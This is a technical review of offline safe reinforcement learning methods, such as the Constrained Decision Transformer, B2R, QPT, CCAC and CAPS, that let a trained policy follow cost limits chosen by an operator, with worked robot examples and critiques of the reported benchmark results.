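Most ways of repairing a dataset prepare a policy for one cost limit. To follow a limit that the operator chooses later, a policy needs the limit as an input and training examples that link different limits to different behaviour. Sequence models get these examples from the recorded data, because each trajectory is an example of how to reach its own total reward and total cost.

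### How the Constrained Decision Transformer works

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), published in 2023, extends the Decision Transformer, which treats control as predicting the next item in a sequence. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, takes a sequence of vectors called tokens and computes each output from the current and earlier tokens. The Decision Transformer uses three tokens per step: the state, the action and the return-to-go, which is the reward still to be collected in the episode. CDT adds a fourth, the cost-to-go, which is the cost still to be incurred. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the network predicts the next action from the ten most recent steps.

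During training, the return-to-go and cost-to-go come from the records, where the rest of each episode is known. At deployment the future is unknown, so the operator supplies the first pair, a target reward R₁ and a cost limit C₁. After each step, the program subtracts what has just happened:

R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t

If a delivery robot starts with a target reward of 7 and a cost limit of 15, then earns 2 and incurs a cost of 4, its target reward becomes 5 and its remaining cost limit, the cost-to-go, becomes 11. These updates require measuring reward and cost at every step, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. If the robot exceeds the limit, the cost-to-go becomes negative. Costs are never negative, so no recorded trajectory contains a negative cost-to-go token, and the network has to extrapolate.

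CDT outputs a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action. Training minimises

−log π(recorded action | tokens) − w × entropy of π

The first term rewards the network for giving the recorded action a high probability. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, and including it with a small weight w discourages the network from producing too narrow a distribution. This loss has no term for predicting costs, so cost influences the policy only through the tokens.

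Liu and colleagues use a small example to argue for policies that choose actions randomly. Three actions earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and have costs of 0, 0 and 10, but the dataset lacks the third. A learner may extrapolate that the third action is both the most rewarding and safe. A deterministic policy would then always take it, at an average cost of 10, while a policy that picks actions in proportion to their reward would take it half the time, at an average cost of 5. The argument depends on the other actions being safer, because randomness raises the cost when the preferred action is safe and the others are not.

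### Requests that no record can satisfy

When the reward and cost targets are impossible to meet together, such as a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, the formula for the ideal sequence model divides zero by zero, and the network's output depends on how it interpolates.

CDT adds examples of impossible requests to the dataset so that the network learns to answer them with the best safe trajectory. The algorithm draws a random cost limit from the recorded range and a reward higher than any recorded at that cost. It then finds the highest-reward trajectory within the limit and copies it, adding one constant to all the return-to-go tokens and another to all the cost-to-go tokens so that the copy starts with the impossible pair. For example, if the request is a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, the best recorded trip within the limit is route C, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 2. The algorithm therefore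 adds 6 to each return-to-go and 3 to each cost-to-go in the copy.

Liu and colleagues removed CDT's additions one at a time on five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10. Rewards are on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, and costs are given as multiples of the limit.

| Version | Reward | Cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
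| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without added examples | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| CDT with deterministic actions | 86.0 | 4.55 | 1 of 5 |
| CDT without the entropy term | 82.5 | 0.74 | 4 of 5 |

Adding a cost token to a Decision Transformer is not enough. The added examples and the random actions both matter, while the entropy term makes little difference. However, the average cost for deterministic actions exaggerates their effect, because a cost of 17.5 on the car-running task raises it sharply. The average over the other four tasks is 1.3.

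In another test, Liu and colleagues kept the limit fixed and raised the target reward. Without the added examples, the cost kept rising until it exceeded the limit, but with them the policy stayed safe even when the target was very high.

The test on unseen limits compared CDT with multi-task behaviour cloning, and CDT's cost levelled off once the limit exceeded the highest recorded cost. The baseline doesn't update the limit as costs occur, so its inputs don't show how much of the limit remains. It also lacks CDT's history of recent steps and its added examples, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helps CDT at unseen limits. The added examples only use limits up to the highest recorded cost, so CDT isn't trained to level off above that point, and the result might not hold on other tasks.

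### When the best record was lucky

CDT also copies actions that succeeded by luck, as in the earlier example of a crowded route that happened to be empty on some trips. The added examples can make this worse. If one trip on the crowded route A earned 10 at a cost of 2, it is the best trip within every limit of 2 or more. The algorithm would then pair it with every impossible request at those limits, and the robot would learn to respond by taking route A.

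Liu and colleagues use two remedies. One pairs each impossible request with a trajectory drawn at random from those near the best one, with closer trajectories more likely. The other divides the plane of total reward and total cost into a grid and deletes the trajectories in cells that contain few. To test the remedies on the drone-running task, they relabelled 0.1% to 2% of the trajectories, all with high cost, as having low cost and high reward.

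With random attachment, the cost was between 0.31 and 0.86 times the limit at all five levels of contamination, compared with 0.58 on clean data. With the grid filter, it was at most 0.99 times the limit for contamination up to 1.5%, and 1.32 times at 2%. The experiment has no run with neither remedy, so it doesn't show how much they help.

In a random environment, the grid filter can also delete the wrong trips. The robot's records contained 20 lucky trips on route A and 20 ordinary trips on route C. Each group puts 20 trips in one cell, so a filter based on counts deletes both groups or keeps both. Distinguishing them requires information about how the street behaves. Liu and colleagues suggest training a model of the environment and discarding trajectories with state changes that are improbable under that model, but they did not test this.

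### Treating the limit as a boundary

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, criticise CDT for using the reward target and the cost limit in the same way. The policy should try to reach the reward target, but it only has to keep its cost within the limit. When an operator sets a cost limit of 15, the examples that match CDT's input are trajectories that cost about 15, and there may be few of them. The delivery robot's data contains none, since its trips cost 30, 12 or 2.

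Their method, B2R, first deletes every trajectory whose total cost C(τ) exceeds the limit κ. It then adds κ − C(τ) to each cost-to-go in the remaining trajectories, so that every trajectory's cost-to-go starts at κ. At a limit of 15, B2R deletes the 800 trips on route A, adds 3 to each cost-to-go for the 180 trips on route B, and adds 13 for the 20 trips on route C. All 200 safe trips are now examples for a limit of 15, and the target reward determines the choice between the two routes. CDT relabels in a similar way, but only for impossible requests, and it keeps the unsafe trajectories with their original labels.

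B2R also changes how the transformer represents time by using rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. Su and colleagues consider this better suited to tracking cost from step to step.

Leaving out the relabelling raised the cost on nearly all nine test tasks, often above the limit, and had little effect on reward. Without the filter, costs were higher and varied more between training runs. Standard position embeddings led to higher cost and lower reward on several tasks. Su and colleagues also tried relabelling by spreading the unused allowance evenly over the steps, assigning it to random steps, or multiplying every cost-to-go by the same factor. The original method, adding a constant, gave the best balance of reward and cost, but all four methods did better than no relabelling.

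#### How B2R compares with CDT

On the DSRL benchmark, B2R's average cost was within the limit on 35 of 38 tasks, and on 20 tasks it had the highest reward of the safe methods. It exceeded the limit on two car-circling tasks, with costs of 2.14 and 1.90 times the limit, and on a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with a cost of 1.36 times the limit. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, in which high reward comes with high cost and few trajectories show the precise control needed near the boundary.

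| Simulator | CDT reward | CDT cost | B2R reward | B2R cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.54 | 1.06 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

B2R gives up some reward for safety on the first two simulators and improves on both measures in MetaDrive. However, CDT uses one policy for all three limits in the benchmark, while B2R filters and relabels the data and trains a separate policy for each limit. The main results show that treating the limit as a boundary helps, but they don't test adaptation to a new limit.

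In a smaller experiment, Su and colleagues did train one policy for several limits. They filtered and relabelled the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, then trained a single model on the merged datasets. Across three tasks, it stayed within the limit in eight of nine combinations of task and limit, as did models trained for one limit each. In the remaining combination, the single model exceeded the limit by 12% and the separately trained model by 8%. One network can therefore learn to follow several limits, but all three were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform at other limits, such as 15 or 30.

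A simpler way to make CDT safer is to request a cost below the real limit. Su and colleagues tried requests of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of the limit on four tasks. On three tasks, CDT was safe at all four settings. On the fourth, a driving task called mediummean, its cost was between 1.85 and 1.97 times the limit at every setting, while B2R's was 0.63 times the limit. Yet the paper's main results give CDT a cost of 0.75 on the same task, so CDT's results vary within the paper as well as between papers.

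Su and colleagues also report that B2R earned more reward than OASIS on six BulletSafetyGym tasks (0.63 against 0.55), but the results are probably not comparable. Their OASIS averages are the same as those Yao and colleagues published for datasets with few safe examples and a single cost limit of 20, while B2R's figures come from the standard datasets and three cost limits.

#### Few safe trajectories

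Su and colleagues tested how B2R performs when filtering leaves little data by training it on random subsets of the safe trajectories at a limit of 10. With 5% of them, the cost was 2.5 times the limit on a task with a circling ball and 2.4 times on one with a circling drone. With 20%, both were safe, at 0.88 and 0.78 times the limit. On mediummean, a driving task, the results were erratic, with costs of 0.33 times the limit at 5% of the data, 2.57 at 20% and 0.09 at 50%. Su and colleagues describe the overall pattern as graceful degradation, which fits the circling tasks better than the driving task.

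Their theoretical guarantee offers little further assurance. It assumes that the total predicted cost of an episode is at most κ − δ/2 for some margin δ, and that the average error per step is at most σ. The probability of staying within the limit is then at least

1 − exp(−(δ − σH)² / (2H C_max²))

where H is the number of steps and C_max the highest cost of a single step. Take a limit of 10, 200 steps and C_max = 1. Even if the model plans to incur no cost at all, which allows δ = 20, and makes almost no errors, the guaranteed probability is only 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The printed proof also establishes less than the theorem claims. With the stated probability, it bounds the cost by κ + δ/2, not by κ.

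### Adding learned values to imitation

B2R changes the training examples, but its policy still copies recorded actions. Two later methods add value functions to the training so that the policy can prefer actions with better estimated consequences. In principle this allows stitching, but it also brings back bootstrapping, which CDT avoids, and the unreliable value estimates for out-of-distribution actions that come with it. The imitation term reduces this problem by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions.

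#### RCDT

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from its bound on how far a sequence model can miss its targets, which grows as matching trajectories become rarer. Its algorithm, RCDT, minimises

−W(τ) × log π(recorded action | tokens) − η Q_r(s, a′) + λ Q_c(s, a′)

Here a′ is an action drawn from the current policy. Q_r and Q_c are its estimated future reward and cost, and η and λ are weights. W(τ) gives more influence to trajectories with high reward and low cost:

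W(τ) = exp(α R(τ)) × sigmoid(b (c_ref − C(τ)))

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when its input is zero, so the weight falls as a trajectory's cost passes the reference c_ref. If c_ref is 15, α is 1 with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, and b is 0.2, each of the robot's trips has a weight of 0.13 on route A, 1.06 on B and 0.93 on C. Route A's share of the total training weight falls from 80% to 33%, while B's rises from 18% to 61% and C's from 2% to 6%.

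The weights depend only on a trajectory's total reward and cost, and all trajectories that match the same request at the start of an episode have the same totals, so they get equal weight. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the policy's first action would therefore be the same with or without the weights. The weights help only because a real network interpolates between requests, so heavily weighted trajectories also affect its actions for requests with few examples.

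The cost term can change the result even with a perfect fit. RCDT adjusts λ during training much as a Lagrangian method does, by comparing the average of Q_c with a reference κ. The RCDT paper describes κ as a reference level for training, and the operator can request other limits at deployment. But the penalty does not depend on the requested limit, so it may also restrict the policy when the operator allows a higher cost.

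The average covers steps from all parts of an episode, so it is a loose check on the total cost. Suppose the robot always takes route A and its cost of 30 builds up evenly along the way. The cost-to-go is 30 at the depot and 0 at the customer, so it averages about 15. With κ set to 15, λ would stop rising even though every trip has a total cost of 30.

The RCDT paper reports consistently better trade-offs between reward and cost on DSRL than earlier methods. It evaluates one trained policy at several cost limits, which tests zero-shot adaptation more directly than B2R's main experiment does.

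#### QPT

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2026, also adds the estimated reward to the policy's training objective and subtracts the estimated cost. It divides each term by its average size so that the same settings have roughly the same effect on tasks with different scales. It keeps CDT's examples of impossible requests.

QPT differs from RCDT at deployment. It feeds the transformer many pairs of target reward and target cost at once and gets a candidate action for each pair. It then discards the actions whose estimated cost exceeds the cost target and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, so the operator no longer has to guess one good reward target.

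The ablation tests, which remove parts of the method, cover two tasks, the driving task harddense and the hopping robot. Each table cell gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Version | harddense | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.04, 1.49 |
| With examples of impossible requests | 0.40, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Same, plus reward term | 0.48, 0.94 | 0.85, 0.99 |
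| Same examples, plus cost term only | 0.43, 0.14 | 0.15, 0.22 |
| Same examples, plus both terms | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.51 |
| Full QPT, with choice among candidates | 0.50, 0.81 | 0.88, 0.45 |

With the reward term alone, the hopping robot's cost almost reaches the limit, while with the cost term alone the robot is safe but earns little reward. Using both terms gives a better balance, and choosing among candidates further improves both reward and cost. The balance is sensitive to the reward term's weight. On the same task, reward increased with the weight up to 1 but fell sharply at 2.

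QPT's cost estimates tend to be too low. The method trains two networks for each estimate and updates them using the smaller output, which guards against overestimates. This is cautious for reward, but for cost the larger output would be the cautious choice.

The second problem is that the rule for discarding actions compares a discounted cost estimate with an undiscounted cost target. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an action leads to a total cost of 100, spread evenly over 1,000 steps. Its discounted cost is about 10, so the action would pass a limit of 10. Unless the implementation rescales one of the two quantities, the check is far too lenient on long tasks.

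With a cost limit of 10, QPT stayed within the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks, while CDT did so on 23 in the same experiment. For each task, the QPT paper selected the configuration with the highest reward among those with a cost below the limit. The paper does not describe a separate test of the chosen configuration, and this kind of selection tends to favour policies that only just pass. QPT's cost was at least 90% of the limit on 13 tasks. On three robot button-pressing tasks, its reward was below that of the worst recorded trajectory, with values as low as −0.33.

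To test adaptation, the developers changed the cost limit given to a trained policy and adjusted the target reward to match. On three tasks where both methods stayed within the limits, they report that QPT did better than CDT. On two button-pressing tasks, CDT earned more reward but exceeded the limits, while QPT stayed within them. These results support the claim that value estimates help across limits, but they cover far fewer tasks than the main result.

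### Planning for the limit and choosing by reward

A diffusion planner avoids the need to choose a reward target in another way. Unlike OASIS, it uses its diffusion model at deployment. It typically generates several possible continuations of the episode from the current state, takes the first action of one of them, and plans again.

SDGD, the planner in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generates trajectories conditioned on the cost limit and uses reward only to choose among them. At a limit of 15, the delivery robot would generate trips suited to that limit and then take the one with the highest reward. Since the operator never requests a reward, they cannot ask for an impossible combination of reward and cost.

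Choosing the trajectory with the highest reward can still lead a planner to exceed the cost limit. Suppose each generated trajectory has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, and those that do always earn more than the safe ones. The planner then picks an unsafe trajectory whenever the candidates include one. The chance of this is 5% with one candidate and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, with ten. Adding candidates therefore raises both reward and risk, unless a separate check removes the unsafe ones first. A planner's generator can also reproduce lucky records, as the generator in OASIS can.

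According to its developers, SDGD met the limit on 36 of 38 DSRL tasks. This count doesn't establish a ranking among the newer methods because they were evaluated differently. B2R's count of 35 uses policies trained separately for each limit, with results averaged over three limits, while QPT's count of 38 uses a single limit and the best passing configuration on each task.

### Several limits at once

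Examples become scarce quickly as the number of cost limits grows. With three costs and ten possible levels for each limit, there are 1,000 combinations, so a dataset of 1,000 trajectories has on average one for each. Real datasets are less evenly spread, because a reckless episode tends to have high costs of every kind. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that its bound extends to several targets, and the bound weakens as fewer trajectories match all of them.

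Treating limits as upper bounds rather than exact targets reduces the problem, because one episode can then serve as a safe example for many combinations of limits. With three costs divided into ten levels each, an episode at the fifth level on every cost matches only one of the 1,000 combinations exactly, but it is a safe example for the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations in which all three limits are at the fifth level or higher. This does not help with combinations that no recorded episode satisfies.

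Liu and colleagues write that CDT can be applied directly to several constraints, but the version that Ni and colleagues adapted struggled to meet them. Ni and colleagues' own method, CORMA, published in October 2026, divides the policy among several expert networks and uses a router network to choose which experts handle each input. This can help when constraints conflict, because separate experts can keep conflicting training examples apart. For instance, if a robot must stay above one speed and below another, an action that lowers one cost may raise the other. A single network trained on examples of both kinds of action may average them into one that suits neither constraint.

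The router must still choose well for combinations of limits absent from training, but the main test of this uses combinations close to the training ones. Its "slight-shift" region allows a root-mean-square change of at most 5%. If a robot was trained with a limit of 20 on each of three costs and only one limit changed, that limit could range from 18.3 to 21.7. If the choice of experts varies smoothly with the limits, almost the same mixture will work.

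Halving one of the three limits changes the combination by 50%/√3, or 29%. That is nearly six times the slight-shift bound and almost twice the 15% that Ni and colleagues call severe. Their stronger evidence is the test on data in which no trajectory met all the limits, although those data still recorded each cost.

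## Value functions and policy switching for any cost limit

A sequence model reproduces recorded behaviour that had the requested outcome, while a value-based learner estimates the reward and cost that each action leads to and compares the estimated cost with the operator's limit. If the delivery robot has estimates of each route's reward and cost at the depot, it can choose a route to suit any limit without further training. These estimates also average over chance outcomes, so a few trips on which route A happened to be empty do not make its estimated cost low.

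### Why one multiplier cannot serve every limit

A policy trained with a single Lagrange multiplier λ can't adapt to every cost limit, because the right λ depends on the limit. For the robot, it is 0.3 for limits between 2 and 12, 1/6 for limits between 12 and 30, and 0 for limits above 30.

Adding the cost limit to the policy's inputs does not make the policy adapt to it if λ stays fixed, because the score, reward minus λ times cost, is then the same for every limit, and so is the best action. Training one policy without this input against all limits at once also fails. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the strictest limit then dominates the others.

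### CCPO: estimating values between the training limits

The 2023 method by Yao and colleagues, CCPO, gives each limit its own value estimates and its own multiplier. It learns by interaction, collecting data under a few limits and estimating the values for the rest. It writes each value function as a product:

Q(s, a | κ) = ψ(s, a) · z(κ)

Here ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit κ. Reward and cost each have their own ψ and z. After training at limits of 20, 40 and 60, the algorithm estimates values for a limit of 50 by computing z(50) and reusing ψ.

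Predicting values for unseen cost limits works if values change smoothly with the limit κ. For the delivery robot, the best reward rises by 1/6 per unit of κ between 12 and 30, but by 0.3 per unit below 12. A learner trained only on limits of 15 and 25 that extrapolated linearly would predict a reward of 5.83 at a limit of 5, where the best reward is actually 4.9.

To train the policy, CCPO first computes an improved distribution over actions for each limit:

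q(a | s, κ) ∝ π(a | s, κ) × exp((Q_r − λ_κ Q_c) / η_κ)

The number η_κ controls how far q may move from the current policy π. The algorithm finds λ_κ and η_κ by solving a small convex optimisation problem for each limit, so it does not have to carry one multiplier over from one limit to the next. The policy network then learns to imitate q at all the sampled limits.

Yao and colleagues trained CCPO at limits of 20, 40 and 60 on five simulated tasks and tested it at 13 limits from 10 to 70. They measured the excess over the limit, counting it as zero when the agent stayed within the limit. CCPO's average excess ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 across the tasks, compared with 2.8 to 23.7 for two standard Lagrangian algorithms that took the limit as an extra input. Blending the outputs of policies trained for neighbouring limits gave mixed results. One such blend had an average excess of 48 on a task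 with a running drone, but 0.2 on a task with a four-legged robot, where CCPO had an average excess of 3.1 and slightly more reward.

The factored value function mattered more for safety than the new policy training method. Without it, the average excess cost rose from 1.6 to 6.4 on a car-circling task and from 3.1 to 10.7 for the four-legged robot. However, CCPO's agents keep collecting data under the training limits, which corrects wrong estimates. An offline learner can't collect new data, so it needs some other protection against its errors.

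### CCAC: pessimism only where the budget would run out

CCAC, by Guo and colleagues, raises the cost estimates of actions that it expects to exceed the limit. Like the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), it labels each recorded step with the cost still to come in that episode and treats this as the remaining budget. It calls a state-action pair "out-of-distribution" for a budget if the action leads to exceeding that budget. This is an unusual use of the term, since the dataset may contain many such pairs, and "over-budget" describes them better.

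#### Generating and flagging samples

Recorded over-budget state-action pairs are limited, so CCAC generates more with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder network compresses a recorded state, action and budget into a short code, and its decoder network reconstructs the state and action from the code and the budget. After training, the decoder turns random codes into new state-action pairs for any given budget. Earlier offline methods used such generators only for actions. CCAC also generates states, so it covers states near the recorded ones.

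A classifier then estimates whether each generated pair is over-budget. The algorithm labels the classifier's training examples by comparing a step's recorded future cost with a budget drawn at random from the dataset. At a budget of 15, it labels the robot's choice of route A, with a future cost of 30, as over-budget and the choice of B or C as within budget. It gives reconstructed pairs the same labels as their originals, assuming that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations. CCAC flags a pair if the classifier's output exceeds 0.5.

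The labels describe what the recorded agents did next, which may not be the best they could have done. A perfectly fitted classifier outputs the share of recorded continuations that exceeded the budget. For example, CCAC flags a street if 60% of the drivers who entered it later started speeding, but not if 40% did. It flags the street in the first case even if a careful driver could have passed through within the budget.

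#### Training the estimates and the policy

The cost estimate Q_c takes the budget as an input and learns by the usual bootstrapping, with the added condition that its average over the flagged pairs must be at least a chosen threshold. Setting this threshold above the largest total cost in the dataset pushes the cost estimates for flagged pairs above any budget. Route A therefore keeps an estimate near 30 when the budget is 30, but gets a much higher one when the budget is 15. According to Guo and colleagues, the reward estimate doesn't need to be pessimistic because high cost estimates already keep the policy away from risky actions. A more cautious reward estimate made little difference on five tasks.

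They also prove that a large enough weight on the condition raises every flagged pair above the threshold. The proof assumes that the generated pairs lie within the behaviour in the dataset, so it does not cover actions that never appear in the data, where value estimates are least reliable.

Finally, CCAC trains a policy π(a | s, κ) to maximise Q_r while keeping Q_c within the budget κ. A small network outputs a separate multiplier λ(κ) for each budget.

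#### Tests below the recorded range

Guo and colleagues tested CCAC on nine tasks in which simulated robots run or circle, with a cost limit of 5 or 10 depending on the task. They then deleted every trajectory with a total cost below 10 or 20, respectively, and retrained, so the test limits were half the lowest total cost left in the data. Earlier tests of CDT on unseen limits had not included this kind of extrapolation to a stricter limit.

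| Method | Reward, all data | Cost, all data | Tasks within the limit | Reward, low-cost data removed | Cost, low-cost data removed | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 0.91 | 0.39 | 9 of 9 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 9 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.90 | 1.84 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 | 2.41 | 0 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.51 | 0.27 | 8 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 9 of 9 |

Costs are given as multiples of the limit. Rewards are scaled from the worst to the best trajectory that stays within the limit, so they are not comparable with DSRL scores. FISOR, the zero-violation diffusion policy, does not adapt to a cost limit.

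Deleting trajectories with low total costs still leaves examples of low remaining budgets. A trajectory with a total cost of 12 has 5 left after its seventh violation, so the data still contain examples of behaviour with a budget of 5, though only from later in an episode. In running and circling tasks, late states probably resemble early ones, so these examples would be useful. They would help less in tasks that change over time, such as driving to a destination.

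In another test, Guo and colleagues doubled the budget halfway through the episode. The training data contain only budgets that shrink, but CCAC used the extra allowance without exceeding it.

CCAC's results do not carry over to other kinds of task. Brahmanage and Kumar ran it as a baseline on DSRL, and it stayed within the cost limit on all eight tasks in their main table that came from its original evaluation. On the table's eight navigation tasks, its cost was 1.4 to 6.1 times the limit. It was safe on all nine driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. Guo and colleagues expect data generation and classification to become a bottleneck as the number of state and action dimensions grows, which may explain the failures. Weaker tuning is another possible explanation, since Brahmanage and Kumar were comparing CCAC with their own method.

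### CAPS: choosing among a few policies at every step

In *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CAPS), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024) train several policies that don't take the cost limit as an input. At deployment, a rule uses the limit to choose among them.

Training starts with two value functions. Q_r estimates future reward if the agent ignores cost, and Q_c estimates future cost if the agent avoids cost as much as possible. One policy follows Q_r, one follows Q_c, and any others follow Q_r − λQ_c for different fixed values of λ. This takes two full runs of an offline learning algorithm regardless of the number of policies, because deriving a policy from trained value functions takes little compute.

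At each step, the rule adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost of each policy's proposed action. It discards any action whose total exceeds κ and takes the remaining action with the highest Q_r. If none remains, it takes the action with the lowest Q_c.

#### One decision in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot has a cost limit of 15, has used 6 of it, and reaches a junction with three streets. Each of three policies would take a different street.

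| Policy | Street | Predicted reward | Predicted future cost | Total with the 6 already used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Plaza | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Reward − 0.2 × cost | Arcade | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Cost only | Back lane | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The rule discards the plaza and selects the arcade. If the operator had set the limit at 25, the rule would have selected the plaza, and at 10 it would have selected the back lane.

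Suppose the network underestimates the plaza's future cost as 8. The total becomes 14, so the plaza passes the check, and the robot chooses it for its higher reward. The expected cost of the trip is then 20, a third over the limit. An overestimate does less harm. If the network puts the arcade's cost at 10, the robot takes the back lane and loses some reward. Since risky streets tend to have higher rewards, the rule is likely to choose one whenever the network underestimates its cost enough for it to pass the check.

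The robot repeats the check at every step, so if the plaza has side exits, a later, better estimate may still send it out. If there are no exits, the robot cannot recover, since falling back on the lowest-cost action does not help.

The predicted cost also assumes that the robot is careful after this step, while the predicted reward assumes that it ignores cost. The robot may therefore be unable to achieve both the predicted cost and the predicted reward, and Chemingui and colleagues describe choosing by Q_r as a heuristic.

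They also tried estimating the reward and cost of each policy separately, which should be more accurate. The separate cost estimates often exceeded the limit, so the agent kept falling back on the lowest-cost action and earned little reward. Separate reward estimates worked about as well as the originals. Accuracy matters more for cost than for reward, which is consistent with the earlier argument about biased estimates.

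#### When the limit is guaranteed

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost under two conditions. Q_c must be exact, and the policies must include the one that minimises cost. The bound depends on how much chance can change the future cost. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all states, actions and time steps, between the lowest achievable future costs of two possible next states. With T steps in an episode and t steps already taken,

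expected future cost ≤ max{lowest achievable future cost, κ − cost so far} + (T − t) × Δ

In a deterministic environment, Δ is 0 and the agent stays within the limit whenever that is possible. With 1,000 steps, a limit of 20 and Δ = 0.01, the bound allows the agent to exceed the limit by 10, or 50%. If chance can ever make one additional violation unavoidable, Δ is at least 1 and the bound allows an excess of at least 1,000. An episode with at most one violation per step can't have more than 1,000 violations, so the bound then guarantees nothing. Chemingui and colleagues say that Δ is small in most of the benchmark environments.

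#### Two policies are nearly enough

CAPS was tested on all 38 DSRL tasks with two underlying algorithms. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from recorded actions only. SAC+BC evaluates the policy's own actions and penalises it for departing from the recorded ones. The table shows how many tasks had an average cost, over the usual three limits, that was within the limit.

| Number of policies | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC |
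|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 of 38 | 30 of 38 |
| 4 | 35 of 38 | 32 of 38 |
| 8 | 32 of 38 | 33 of 38 |

Chemingui and colleagues chose two policies, one that maximizes reward and one that minimizes cost, because this avoids having to choose values of λ. Two policies can be enough when the agent can switch between them at every step. For example, a robot with a speed limit can run fast until it has nearly used up its cost budget, then slow down.

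Switching between the reward policy and the cost policy is not enough when a choice commits the agent for a long time. At the depot with a cost limit of 15, the reward policy chooses route A, which fails the check, so the robot takes the cost policy's choice, route C, and earns 4. A third policy with λ = 0.2 would choose route B, which earns 7. Even with that policy, the robot never reaches the best average reward of 7.5, because the check excludes route A from every trip.

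The policies share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. Sharing makes the cost policy less conservative and, with IQL, often makes the reward policy safer. With SAC+BC, however, it can push the cost over the limit. On one car-circling task, sharing raised the reward from 0.24 to 0.66 but the cost from 0.20 to 4.98 times the limit.

#### One trained agent at many limits

CDT stayed within the cost limit on 19 of the 38 tasks, and CAPS with IQL did so on 34. CDT often got higher rewards, averaging 0.54 against 0.36 on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. Chemingui and colleagues also tested each agent at single limits without retraining, with limits twice as high on the SafetyGymnasium tasks as on the others.

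| Limit, SafetyGymnasium / other tasks | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 11 of 38 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 of 38 | 24 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 of 38 | 32 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 of 38 | 35 of 38 | 25 of 38 |

CAPS was better than CDT at every limit, but it failed on about half of the tasks at the strictest one. This fits the earlier argument that a biased cost estimate is most harmful under tight limits.

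### BCRL: learning which budgets are still enough

BCRL, by Brahmanage and Kumar, uses the same cost estimate as CAPS but applies it during training. It starts from their test for feasible states, in which V(s) is the lowest expected future cost from state s and a budget δ is enough if V(s) ≤ δ. Treating the remaining budget as part of the state gives a set of pairs:

feasible set = {(s, δ) : V(s) ≤ δ}

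Within this set, at least one action always satisfies Q_c(s, a) ≤ δ, and the agent may take only such actions. With a budget of 15, the robot at the depot may take B or C but not A.

#### Updating the budget when chance intervenes

The simplest update subtracts the cost just incurred from the limit after each step. Brahmanage and Kumar also divide the result by the discount factor γ, because their limit applies to the discounted cost. In a deterministic environment, this update keeps the agent inside the feasible set.

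The rule can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 and can enter a street that is equally likely to be empty, with a lowest future cost of 2, or crowded, with a lowest future cost of 14. Ignoring discounting and any cost at this step, the expected cost is 8, so entering the street is admissible. But if the street turns out to be crowded, no action is admissible, because even the lowest future cost exceeds the budget.

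BCRL therefore uses a "soft" update:

new budget = V(s′) + (δ − Q_c(s, a)) / γ

The robot had 10 − 8 = 2 units to spare and keeps them in either case, so its budget becomes 2 + 2 = 4 in the empty street and 14 + 2 = 16 in the crowded one. The average is still 10 because the lower budget in the empty street offsets the higher one in the crowded street. If V and Q_c are exact and the original limit is achievable, every policy that takes only admissible actions has an expected discounted cost within the limit. A single trip can still exceed it, as in the crowded street.

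As with CAPS, the restriction can exclude the best policy, because at a limit of 15 it rules out any mixture with route A.

#### Training without a multiplier

BCRL first learns V and Q_c from the recorded costs alone. Brahmanage and Kumar do this with IQL, using expectile regression to bias the estimates towards the lowest cost among recorded actions.

It then gives each recorded step a budget, drawn at random between Q_c(s, a) and the highest possible discounted cost, and computes the next budget with the update rule. This uses every record and keeps each example within its budget. Trips on route A become examples only for budgets of 30 or more, trips on route B for 12 or more, and trips on route C for 2 or more.

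Finally, an ordinary offline algorithm maximises reward on these examples, with the budget as part of the state. It needs no multiplier, because the examples already exclude actions the budget does not allow. The policy stays inside the feasible set only because it stays close to the examples, but Brahmanage and Kumar found no need for an extra penalty.

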